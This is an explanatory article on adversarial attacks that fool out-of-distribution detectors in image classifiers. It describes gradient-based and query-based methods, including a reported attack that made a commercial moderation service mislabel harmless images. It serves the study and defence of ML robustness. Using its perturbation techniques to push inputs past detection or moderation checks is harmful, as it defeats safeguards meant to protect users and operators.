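# Adversarially crafted inputs that fool out-of-distribution detectors

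## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it can be attacked

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a check that runs alongside a machine-learning model and rejects inputs unlike those the model learned from. An image classifier needs one because it assigns every picture to one of its known classes, whatever the picture shows. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, demonstrate both the check and its weakness on a photograph of a chimpanzee. Their classifiers sort small images into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of animal and vehicle photographs with no chimpanzee class. An ordinary classifier labelled the chimpanzee with high confidence (the largest class probability in its output). A second classifier had also been trained on millions of unrelated pictures, a technique called outlier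 exposure, and it correctly gave the photograph low confidence. The researchers then searched for a nearby image that would raise this confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found a hardly visible change that made the second classifier overconfident.

An in-distribution (ID) input is of a kind that the model's training covered, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the classes or conditions in the training data. For image classifiers, the distinction usually depends on what the image depicts rather than how it looks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of detection methods, treats a car as OOD for an animal classifier but a blurry picture of a dog as ID, because "dog" is one of the classifier's labels.

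### Scores and thresholds

A detector consists of a score s(x), which turns an input x into a single number, and a threshold. The detector accepts x as ID if s(x) reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise. A high score therefore means a familiar input, although some papers, including that of Zhang and colleagues, flip the sign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to pick the threshold, which is to set it without using OOD data so that a high fraction of ID data, for example 95%, passes.

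Many common scores are post-hoc, meaning that they come from an already trained classifier without any retraining. Some start from the logits, the raw numbers (one per class) that the softmax function converts into probabilities. Others start from the features, the numbers that a layer before the output produces. Five scores recur in work on attacks:

- The maximum softmax probability is simply the confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it, on the observation that OOD images tend to get lower values than correctly classified ones.
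- The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, exponentiates the logits, adds them up and takes the logarithm of the sum.
- ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), computes the confidence after dividing the logits by a constant called the temperature, and beforehand nudges the input slightly in the direction that raises the score.
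- The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance from the input's features to the nearest class average, after a rescaling that allows for how the training features spread and correlate.
- The nearest-neighbour score is the negative distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training image. Sun and colleagues use k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

The choice of score matters even without an attack. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image with a photograph of a house number, which is OOD. The softmax confidences are nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level, which is what distinguished the two images in this pair.

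ODIN perturbs inputs using the same calculation as the attacks described below. It moves each pixel value a small step along the sign of the score's gradient. It does this to every input because, on ordinary data, the step widens the gap between ID and OOD scores. An attacker takes many such steps, but only on OOD inputs.

### Measuring detection without an attacker

Some OOD data are much harder to reject than others. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, calls data near-OOD when only the meaning differs from the training data, and far-OOD when the style or domain visibly differs too. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues take near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 (other objects from the same source) and Tiny ImageNet. Their far-OOD images show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 varied classes blur the distinction, they group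 the test sets by how well detectors performed on them, so near-OOD results there are low partly by definition.

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. An uninformative score gets 50%. Values far below 50%, which are common under attack, mean that OOD inputs usually score higher than ID inputs.

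AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector uses only one. FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Detectors with similar AUROCs can have quite different FPR95s. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Liu and colleagues, the confidence and energy detectors had average AUROCs of 90.9% and 91.9%, but their FPR95s were 51% and 33%.

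Zhang and colleagues measured these AUROC values, in per cent, on images that nobody had tampered with:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
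| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | – | – |

No score is best on every benchmark. The nearest-neighbour score is the best post-hoc score on CIFAR-10 but does worse than plain confidence on near-OOD ImageNet data. ODIN does worse than plain confidence on CIFAR-10, although its original paper reported that it cut the share of accepted OOD images from 34.7% to 4.3%. Different testing methods may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work, including ODIN's, tuned its settings on test samples, while they used separate validation images.

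Outlier exposure, in the last row, changes the classifier itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a trained classifier and continued its training on two kinds of image at once. On ID images the loss was the usual one, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. On images from a large unrelated collection, a second loss term rewarded class probabilities close to uniform, that is, close to 1/K for each of K classes. For CIFAR-10 the collection was 80 Million Tiny Images, scraped from the web, from which the researchers had removed the CIFAR images. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on test sets that played no part in the training. (Their FPR95 figures are not comparable with those above, because they count false alarms on ID inputs at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD ones.)

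The second loss term applies to the outlier images but does not directly constrain the classifier's output on similar images. A classifier can satisfy it and still be far more confident on a slightly altered outlier image, as happened with the chimpanzee.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker can make a detector accept an out-of-distribution input or reject an in-distribution one. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with a self-driving car. If an attacker slightly alters the image of a mailbox so that its score rises above the threshold, the detector accepts it and the classifier has to give it one of the known labels, perhaps "stop sign". The car then takes the wrong action. If the attacker instead alters the image of a real stop sign so that its score falls below the threshold, the detector rejects it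 and the car fails to act on the sign.

Most work considers only attacks that perturb an OOD input so that the detector accepts it. One reason is that after a wrong acceptance the system gives a confident answer and raises no alarm, which defeats the detector's purpose. A wrong rejection at least triggers whatever fallback the system has, such as a human operator or a safe state. Which error is worse depends on that fallback, which helps more in a hospital with a radiologist on hand than in a car approaching a junction. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) gives two further reasons for perturbing only OOD inputs. First, an imperceptible change should never turn an unrelated image into an ID one, whereas a perturbed ID image may be so atypical that rejecting it is arguably correct. Second, training a classifier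 to withstand perturbations of ID images lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones.

Chen and colleagues lower the scores of ID images and raise those of OOD images. Changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 raised the FPR95 of outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 from 4.47% to 99.99%. An attacker can do more by shifting both groups' scores than by shifting one, so these results are not directly comparable with those from attacks on OOD inputs alone.

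A test must also specify how much the input may change, because a detector that withstands changes of one size may fail against slightly larger ones. The usual limit is a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a given distance of the original. In the l-infinity ball of radius ε, no pixel value may change by more than ε. An l2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others barely change. The altered input must also remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Radii vary widely between tests. Bitterwolf and colleagues use 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

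Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the parameters of the model and the detector and can compute gradients through both. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, or prepare images on a different model and hope that they also fool the target. Most published tests are white-box, on the reasoning that a defence should not depend on secrecy.

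An attacker may know the type of detector but not its fitted parameters, and one recent result suggests that keeping those parameters secret may offer little protection. The attack in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) makes large changes to CIFAR-10 images while keeping the classifier's output on a desired class, and adds a small penalty on the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis detector caught every image made without the penalty and none made with it. A second detector, which the researchers had fitted on separate data and the attack had never used, also caught none of the images made with the penalty. Knowing the type of detector was therefore enough, but the attack did optimise against the classifier itself, so the result is not evidence about an attacker who knows neither the detector nor the classifier.

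That attack also had to produce a particular class, which many attacks on detectors do not require. For the chimpanzee, high confidence in any of the ten classes was enough, but the mailbox had to be classified as a stop sign and not as a speed limit. If the detector relies on confidence, the attacker can fool both it and the classifier by raising the probability of "stop sign" far enough. If the detector measures distances between features, the attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector together, usually by giving each its own term in the objective.

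### Gradient attacks on the score

The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). Against classifiers, PGD normally raises the loss, the penalty for missing the correct label. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Data*, that attacks on detectors follow the gradient of the detection score instead. Attackers have little alternative with OOD inputs. An image of a chimpanzee, for example, has no correct label among the CIFAR-10 classes, so there is no ordinary loss to raise.

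The attack starts at the original image or at a random point in the perturbation ball. It computes the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which each value should move to raise the score. It moves all the values by a fixed small step in those directions. Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, goes back to the nearest permitted value; this is the projection. The cycle then repeats. With α for the step size and Π for the projection, one cycle is

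x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇s(x(t))) ].

To make the detector reject an ID image, the attacker reverses the sign and walks downhill.

Some attacks optimise a proxy for the detection score. Chen and colleagues attack confidence-based detectors by lowering the entropy of the class probabilities for OOD images, which concentrates the probability on one class, and by pushing the probabilities for ID images towards uniform. Their attack takes ten steps of size 1/255. Meinke and colleagues optimise the final detection score directly, with up to 500 steps and several starting points.

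The extra effort is needed because training for low confidence on outliers tends to flatten the output around them. Where the output is exactly flat, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, so the detector looks robust even if a high-confidence image lies elsewhere in the ball. This is a form of gradient masking, in which zero or misleading gradients stall the attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues met it repeatedly on MNIST. They responded by starting attacks from images with increased contrast and from the best attack images found against other models. Without those borrowed images, one of the older defences in their comparison would have looked much more robust than it was. Meinke and colleagues added SquareAttack, a black-box method that searches at random with 5,000 queries and needs no gradient. A ten-step attack from one starting point is therefore a fairly weak test of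 a defence.

### Why small changes add up

A made-up example shows how changes too small to see can move a score so far. The numbers are illustrative and describe no particular network. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Suppose that one logit responds linearly to the pixel values near some OOD image, and that the average absolute gradient is 0.05, so that raising a typical value by 0.1 moves the logit by only 0.005. The attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, about 0.031. The best strategy is to move every value by the full amount in whichever direction raises the logit, and the gains add up:

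3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8.

Suppose also that all ten logits were equal beforehand, so the confidence was 10%, the lowest possible value. If the other nine don't change, the confidence becomes e^4.8 / (e^4.8 + 9), or about 93%. A detector with any sensible threshold would have rejected the original image, but the altered one looks in-distribution.

Random noise of the same size would barely move the logit, because the gains and losses mostly cancel. If all the gradients are equally large, choosing the direction of each value's change at random typically moves the logit by about 0.09. The attack moves it more than fifty times as far because it gets all 3,072 signs right. Good results on noisy images are therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

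At the radius of 0.01 used in the chimpanzee case, the same linear score would rise by only about 1.5, and the confidence would reach 34%. Strong overconfidence at that radius therefore requires steeper gradients than the example assumes, or logits for other classes that fall at the same time. Real networks are also nonlinear, so the best direction changes as the input changes, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

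### Worst-case AUROC and its two bounds

To summarise performance under attack in one number, Meinke and colleagues use a worst-case AUROC. Draw a random ID input x and a random OOD input z, and let the attacker replace z by the highest-scoring input in its ball. The worst-case AUROC is the probability that x still scores higher:

P( s(x) > max s(z′) ), where the maximum runs over all z′ with ‖z′ − z‖∞ ≤ ε.

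The attacker perturbs each OOD input separately and leaves the ID inputs unchanged, and the measure averages over the OOD inputs. A stricter measure could let the attacker pick the worst OOD image in the set, but Meinke and colleagues reject it as uninformative because one high-confidence image would bring the result close to zero.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, so researchers bracket it. An actual attack finds some input in the ball, and the score of that input cannot exceed the true maximum. Putting attack scores in place of the maximum makes the detector look at least as good as it really is, and the result, the adversarial AUROC, is an upper limit on the worst case. A mathematical proof can work from the other side by giving a value that no input in the ball exceeds. Using those proved values yields the guaranteed AUROC, which is a lower limit.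 In short,

guaranteed AUROC ≤ worst-case AUROC ≤ adversarial AUROC.

The range of possible values for a detector's worst-case AUROC can only narrow as better attacks lower its upper limit and tighter proofs raise its lower limit. Without a proven lower limit, a high adversarial AUROC may therefore reflect either a sound defence or a weak attack.

Bitterwolf and colleagues report both limits on worst-case AUROC for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and a radius of 0.01. Outlier exposure had an ordinary AUROC of 92.4% and an adversarial AUROC of 11.0%, so after the attack a random ID image outscored a random OOD image only about one time in nine. Its guaranteed AUROC was zero because the method of proof gave no useful ceiling on its confidence. One version of GOOD, a method that trains the network to have provable ceilings, had a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% and an adversarial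 AUROC of 48.2%. Its true worst case lies between these two values, apart from sampling error (the attack ran on 1,000 images). That is slightly worse than chance but well above the worst case for outlier exposure, which had an upper limit of 11.0%.

Neither limit determines how a detector performs at a working threshold. Meinke and colleagues also examined FPR95 under attack and found that no method then available, including their own, could prove a useful limit on the share of perturbed OOD images the detector would accept.

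## Noise images optimised to look familiar, and training against them

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, found that a classifier can give random noise the lowest possible confidence and still be almost certain about an optimised version of the same noise. Noise ought to be the easiest OOD input to reject because, unlike the chimpanzee photograph, it has almost nothing in common with the animal pictures in CIFAR-10. Hein et al. also proved that a very common kind of network becomes overconfident far from its training data, and they proposed a way of training against optimised noise that later defences adapted.

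In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved patterned images that AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled with near certainty although people saw no object in them. Later networks have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (2025) describes a simple hill-climbing search, with no access to gradients, that finds images classifiers label with high confidence even though almost every pixel is blank.

### Why confidence grows far from the training data

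The theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU unit computes max(0, t), so it passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For any given input, each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a chain of matrix multiplications and additions, which collapses into a single one:

f(x) = Vx + a.

Here f(x) is the list of logits, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a holds one constant per class. Each on/off pattern has its own V and a, which apply in one region of the input space. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling fit this description, so the theorem covers most image classifiers in use at the time.

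Suppose that no region's V has two identical rows. The theorem then states that for almost every input x there is a class k whose probability tends to 1 as a growing factor α multiplies x:

e^{f_k(αx)} / Σ_r e^{f_r(αx)} → 1 as α → ∞.

The proof follows the ray that starts at the origin and runs through x. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and enter it again, so the ray crosses each region at most once. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, V and a no longer change, and the logit of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. Every logit now changes at a constant rate. The class with the highest rate, k*, pulls away from all the others, and its probability is

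1 / ( 1 + Σ_{l≠k*} exp( α⟨v_l − v_k*, x⟩ + a_l − a_k* ) ).

Each ⟨v_l − v_k*, x⟩ is negative, so every exponential shrinks towards zero as α grows, whatever the constants are. The word "almost" excludes inputs on which two classes tie for the highest rate, but these have zero volume. The condition on the rows is also weak. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the network's output were constant.

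Confidence can grow quickly with α. In an invented example with ten classes and the constants set to zero, the leading logit gains 0.5 on each of the others whenever α rises by 1. The confidence is 15% at α = 1, 94% at α = 10 and above 99.9% at α = 20.

Temperature scaling, which ODIN uses, cannot prevent this. Dividing the logits by a temperature T divides all the rates by T but doesn't change which class has the highest rate. With T = 1,000, the invented network would need an α 1,000 times larger to reach the same confidence, but the limit would still be 1. The temperature also lowers the confidence of ID images, which never reaches 1, so a sufficiently distant input outscores them all. ODIN's other step nudges the input towards a higher score, which is the wrong direction for a distant input. Letting the classifier abstain when its confidence is low also fails, because its confidence on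 these inputs is high.

Other measures of uncertainty have a similar problem. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved under somewhat different conditions that scaling a single feature is enough to make a ReLU classifier's uncertainty settle at a fixed level and stop changing with distance. Their result also holds for several scores computed from ensembles of networks.

### From unbounded inputs to images

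The theorem does not directly apply to images, because every image lies in the box [0,1]^d, where d is the number of pixel values, and multiplying an image by a large factor takes it out of the box. The theorem is a more immediate concern for quantities that can grow without limit, such as time. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, prove a version for classifiers that predict the severity of the disease from a brain scan and a date. Their training data end in 2008, and a standard ReLU classifier becomes overconfident as the date moves far beyond them. Treating the weights of the last layer as uncertain reduces this overconfidence.

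To measure how much scaling real networks need, Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest factor, starting from 1, that brought the network's confidence on each image to 99.9%. Across 10,000 trials, the median factor was 8.1 for a standard CIFAR-10 classifier and 45.3 for one trained with ACET, the stronger of their two defences. On MNIST, ACET raised the median from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15, but on CIFAR-100 the median was 9.9 with and without it. Even where ACET made overconfidence harder to reach, the theorem still applies, because an ACET network is still a ReLU network.

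The researchers then clipped the scaled images, setting every value above 1 to 1 so that they were valid images again. After scaling by 8.1, this affects any value that began above about 0.12, which is roughly 88% of the values in uniform noise. The clipped image is therefore mostly white with scattered darker or coloured dots. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images, while the ACET classifier was that confident on 3.4% of its own scaled and clipped images. ACET was much less successful for a classifier of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), which remained overconfident on 50.2%.

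So scaling can produce overconfidence inside the box, but the theorem does not predict how often ordinary OOD images will cause it. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that plain confidence scores between 75% and 99% at detecting unoptimised OOD images, and argues that deep networks tend to be less certain about unfamiliar data. Architecture also matters. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored examples, approach uniform class probabilities far from those examples. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer, keeps the expected output bounded at any distance. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to predict a number, and a classifier's bounded logits can still differ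 enough to give high confidence.

### Two ways of training on noise

Since adjusting the output afterwards does not help, Hein and colleagues changed the training. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds random noise images to the training data and penalises confidence on them. Write Conf(x) for the confidence on an input x, and Z for a random noise image. CEDA minimises

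(1/N) Σ_i L_CE(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ E[ log Conf(Z) ].

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the N labelled images, where y_i is the correct class. The second is the average logarithm of the confidence on noise, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable. The weight λ was 1, and half of each training batch was noise.

CEDA closely resembles outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues were developing at the same time. The main difference is that outlier exposure uses real photographs where CEDA uses noise. Their penalties also have slightly different formulas, but Bitterwolf and colleagues describe this difference as typically minor in practice.

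Both methods lower the confidence only at the outlier images themselves. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) lowers the highest confidence that an attack can find nearby:

(1/N) Σ_i L_CE(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ E[ max log Conf(u) ], where the maximum runs over all u with ‖u − Z‖∞ ≤ ε.

ACET estimates this maximum with PGD. At each training step it draws new noise images, runs the attack on each and applies the penalty to the resulting images. This lowers the confidence where the current network is most vulnerable, so the next round of attacks has to find other weak points. Hein and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and ran 40 steps of 0.0075 each, just enough to get from the centre of the ball to its edge if every step goes in the same direction. The attack makes training much slower than with CEDA, and the computation required is similar to that of ordinary adversarial training.

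The researchers made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing every pixel value at random. They then blurred all of the images, which replaced the fine grain with larger blotches, and stretched the contrast back to the full range.

Neither CEDA nor ACET reduced accuracy much. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 8.87% for both the standard classifier and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET. On the other three datasets, both defences had test errors within 0.8 percentage points of the standard classifier's.

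### Random noise and optimised noise

For the test, Hein and colleagues made noise images by the same recipe and attacked each of them with PGD to maximise the confidence. The radius was again 0.3, but the attack took 200 steps, five times as many as in training. The AUROC values, in per cent, compare the confidence on ordinary test images with the confidence on noise, first random and then optimised:

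| Training data | Noise | Standard | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | optimised | 3.1 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | random | 94.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | optimised | 0.4 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | optimised | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | random | 67.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | optimised | 0.0 | 1.5 | 99.8 |

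On CIFAR-10, CEDA separated random noise from real images perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0% and an average confidence on the noise of 10%, the lowest possible value. On the optimised noise, its FPR95 rose to 98.3% and its average confidence to 98.5%, and it did no better than the standard classifier. ACET's FPR95 on the optimised noise was 0.8%.

A perfect score on random noise is no evidence of how a detector handles images close to that noise. CEDA's penalty covers only the images that its noise recipe produces. Small random changes to a noise image mostly give similar noise, which CEDA also handles, and almost never give the high-confidence images that an attack finds. Adding more random noise to the training data would therefore be a very slow way to find these images.

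In an interview with CVPR Daily, a conference newspaper, Hein said that training on noise alone is not enough because a search around the noise images for high confidence is "always successful". The exception was MNIST, where that search nearly always failed against CEDA. Later evidence suggests that this was not due to a weak attack, although gradient masking is common on this dataset. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran a stronger set of attacks, also at radius 0.3, on a CEDA model that they had trained on photographs, and its adversarial AUROC around uniform noise on MNIST was still 100%.

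Detectors that were not trained on noise also perform much worse on optimised noise than on random noise. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, tested several on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise as the OOD data. The AUROC was 98.8% for both ODIN and outlier exposure, and 100% for a Mahalanobis detector. When the attack could search a large region around each noise image, all three AUROCs fell to 0%.

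### Unaltered photographs as outliers

A detector in use is more likely to meet unfamiliar photographs than blurred noise. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested their classifiers on other image collections, without attacking them. These are again AUROC values in per cent:

| Training data | OOD images | Standard | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| SVHN | classrooms | 94.5 | 98.4 | 99.7 |
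| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.0 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 72.0 |

Training on noise helped greatly when one dataset showed house numbers and the other showed objects or scenes. It made almost no difference when both contained photographs of objects or scenes. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 85.6% after standard training and 85.2% after ACET. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on images whose structure resembles the training data. Real photographs work better as training outliers here. In Meinke and Hein's tests on the same pair of datasets, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 95.3%, compared with 87.3% for a standard classifier.

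Of ACET's two CIFAR-10 results, only the 99.9% on optimised noise measures resistance to an attack. The 85.2% is for unmodified CIFAR-100 images. Hein and colleagues did not test an attack that starts from an unrelated photograph, like the one in the chimpanzee case, so their experiment does not show whether training around noise protects against such attacks.

Another experiment tested whether low confidence would expose adversarially altered ID test images, using an attack radius of 0.1 for CIFAR-10. ACET's training had not included such images. With ACET, the AUROC for distinguishing altered from unaltered images rose from 3.4% to 51.2%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

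### How much the noise result supports

A radius of 0.3 lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 30% of the full range, which is 30 times the radius in the chimpanzee case. Such a change would be obvious on a photograph, but its visibility hardly matters on noise, because the original already looks wrong. However, an attacker with that much freedom could draw the faint outline of a real object on the noise, which would partly justify a confident answer. Hein and colleagues looked at examples of the optimised images and found no structure resembling the training classes.

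The large radius makes ACET's result stronger and the failures of the other two classifiers less surprising. A network that is robust to all changes within a radius of 0.3 is also robust to smaller ones, but a network that fails at 0.3 may not fail at 0.01. Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers using images within 0.01 of uniform noise. AUROC fell from 90.8% to 56.4% for a standard classifier and from 97.3% to 70.5% for their photograph-trained version of CEDA. These drops are serious, but AUROC stayed far above the values near 3% in the 2018 experiment, which also used blurred noise.

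ACET's results depend on the strength of the attack. On CIFAR-100, each attack either raised confidence to 100% or failed to raise it, and attacks on ACET nearly always failed. This could be due to real robustness or gradient masking, and the published tests included no gradient-free attack to distinguish the two. The results also depend on the shape of the region attacked. When Meinke and Hein trained ACET around uniform noise at radius 0.3 and then attacked it in a differently shaped region, its AUROC was 35.9% on CIFAR-10 and 5.4% on SVHN.

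ACET also gives no guarantee about images that its attack misses. During training, PGD finds a high-confidence image in the ball, but not necessarily the worst one, so the penalty can be small while a worse image remains. The 99.9% figure is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC, with no useful lower bound. The theorem also guarantees that the defence fails at some distance outside the box of valid images. In a presentation of the work printed in CVPR Daily, Hein acknowledged that "asymptotically the problem of overconfident predictions persists".

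## Attacks on scores computed from a finished classifier

Unlike CEDA and ACET, which change how a classifier is trained, a post-hoc detector uses the classifier as it is. Ordinary training doesn't stop the detector's score from rising steeply close to an OOD image, so an attacker with access to the network can usually push the score over the threshold with a change too small to see.

### Softmax and Mahalanobis scores

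Chen and colleagues wrote two versions of their ten-step attack. The version for softmax-based detectors works on the class probabilities, as described earlier. The version for Mahalanobis detectors has to deal with distances from several layers at once. For each layer ℓ, the detector computes a Mahalanobis score M_ℓ(x). A logistic regression then combines the layers into a probability that the input is ID:

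p(x) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x) + b) ) ).

The weights α_ℓ and the constant b come from fitting the regression to ID and outlier images. Every part of this formula is differentiable, so the attack computes the gradient of p with respect to the pixels and uses it to raise p for OOD images and lower it for ID images.

The researchers attacked classifiers of CIFAR-10 and of GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. These are average AUROC values, in per cent, over six sets of OOD images, for attacks that change both the ID and the OOD images:

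| Classifier | Score | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 91.6 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 93.9 | 28.5 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 88.5 | 32.5 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| Traffic signs | Confidence | 98.5 | 73.3 | 26.1 | 6.4 |
| Traffic signs | ODIN | 98.8 | 75.4 | 27.4 | 6.5 |
| Traffic signs | Mahalanobis | 98.3 | 70.5 | 26.4 | 7.8 |

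On CIFAR-10, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score appear more robust than plain confidence at a perturbation radius of 1/255, but this may be due to the attacks used. Both detectors slightly perturb the input before scoring it, and the attacks ignore this step. The attack on ODIN also ignores its temperature scaling. Attacks that included these steps might well have done more damage, so the figures for the two detectors are loose upper limits on their robustness.

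The traffic-sign detectors kept an AUROC above 70% at 1/255 but did badly at a working threshold. The attack raised their FPR95 from below 1.5% to 76% for ODIN, 98% for confidence and 100% for the Mahalanobis score.

### Turning an unrelated image into a chosen class

A year earlier, *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) had tested a harder task for the attacker. The attack starts from an unrelated image and must make a CIFAR-10 classifier assign it to a randomly chosen class while the detector accepts it. PGD lowers the cross-entropy loss for that class over 100 steps. The attack needs no separate loss term for the detector because both tested detectors rely on confidence.

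ODIN detected more than 78% of the unaltered images in every OOD set. At a radius of 16/255, it missed 97.4% of the altered ImageNet photographs, 98.7% of the altered photographs from the internet and 99.8% of the altered handwritten digits. At 8/255, it missed 69% to 82% of the altered images in these sets.

Gaussian noise was the exception, with 4.2% missed at the larger radius. This result, which seems to contradict the finding that optimised noise easily produces high confidence, depended on the network. The main test used a DenseNet, but with a wide residual network, almost all the optimised noise got past ODIN.

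Sehwag and colleagues' second detector was a classifier that they had trained, following an earlier group's method, to give near-uniform probabilities on synthetic images near the edge of the training data. It missed at most 47.5% of the altered images. The miss rate stayed well below 100% even when they removed the limit on the perturbation. An attacker with no limit could replace the image with a real CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector would accept 95% of the time. The attack must therefore have been getting stuck, which the researchers suspected was due to uninformative gradients, so the 47.5% figure is weak evidence that the detector is robust.

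Adversarial training, which teaches a network to label perturbed training images correctly, did not solve the problem either. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way, so its training had covered only inputs close to ID images. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the attack made the classifier assign the target class to 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 54.9% of images from VOC12 (a set of object photographs) and 87.9% of noise images.

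Two further experiments tested more realistic settings. In one, the researchers attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service without access to its network, estimating gradients from the scores it returned with about 3,000 queries per attack. They started from 30 images of digits, clothing or noise, all of which the service had rated "safe". The attack could make the service place each image in any of the four objectionable categories, with an average confidence of 0.7. Someone could use such images to flood human moderators with harmless material. In the other experiment, a traffic-sign classifier assigned printed signs designed by the researchers to the intended class 95.2% of the time. The researchers had randomly varied the lighting, angle and size during optimisation so that the signs would work in different conditions. Neither experiment included an OOD detector, so the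 results are evidence only about how classifiers handle unrelated inputs.

### Large pretrained models and CLIP

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested whether better features make a detector harder to attack. It used a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, which had been pretrained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-100. Using the Mahalanobis score, the model distinguished CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 97.98%, slightly above the human figure of about 96%.

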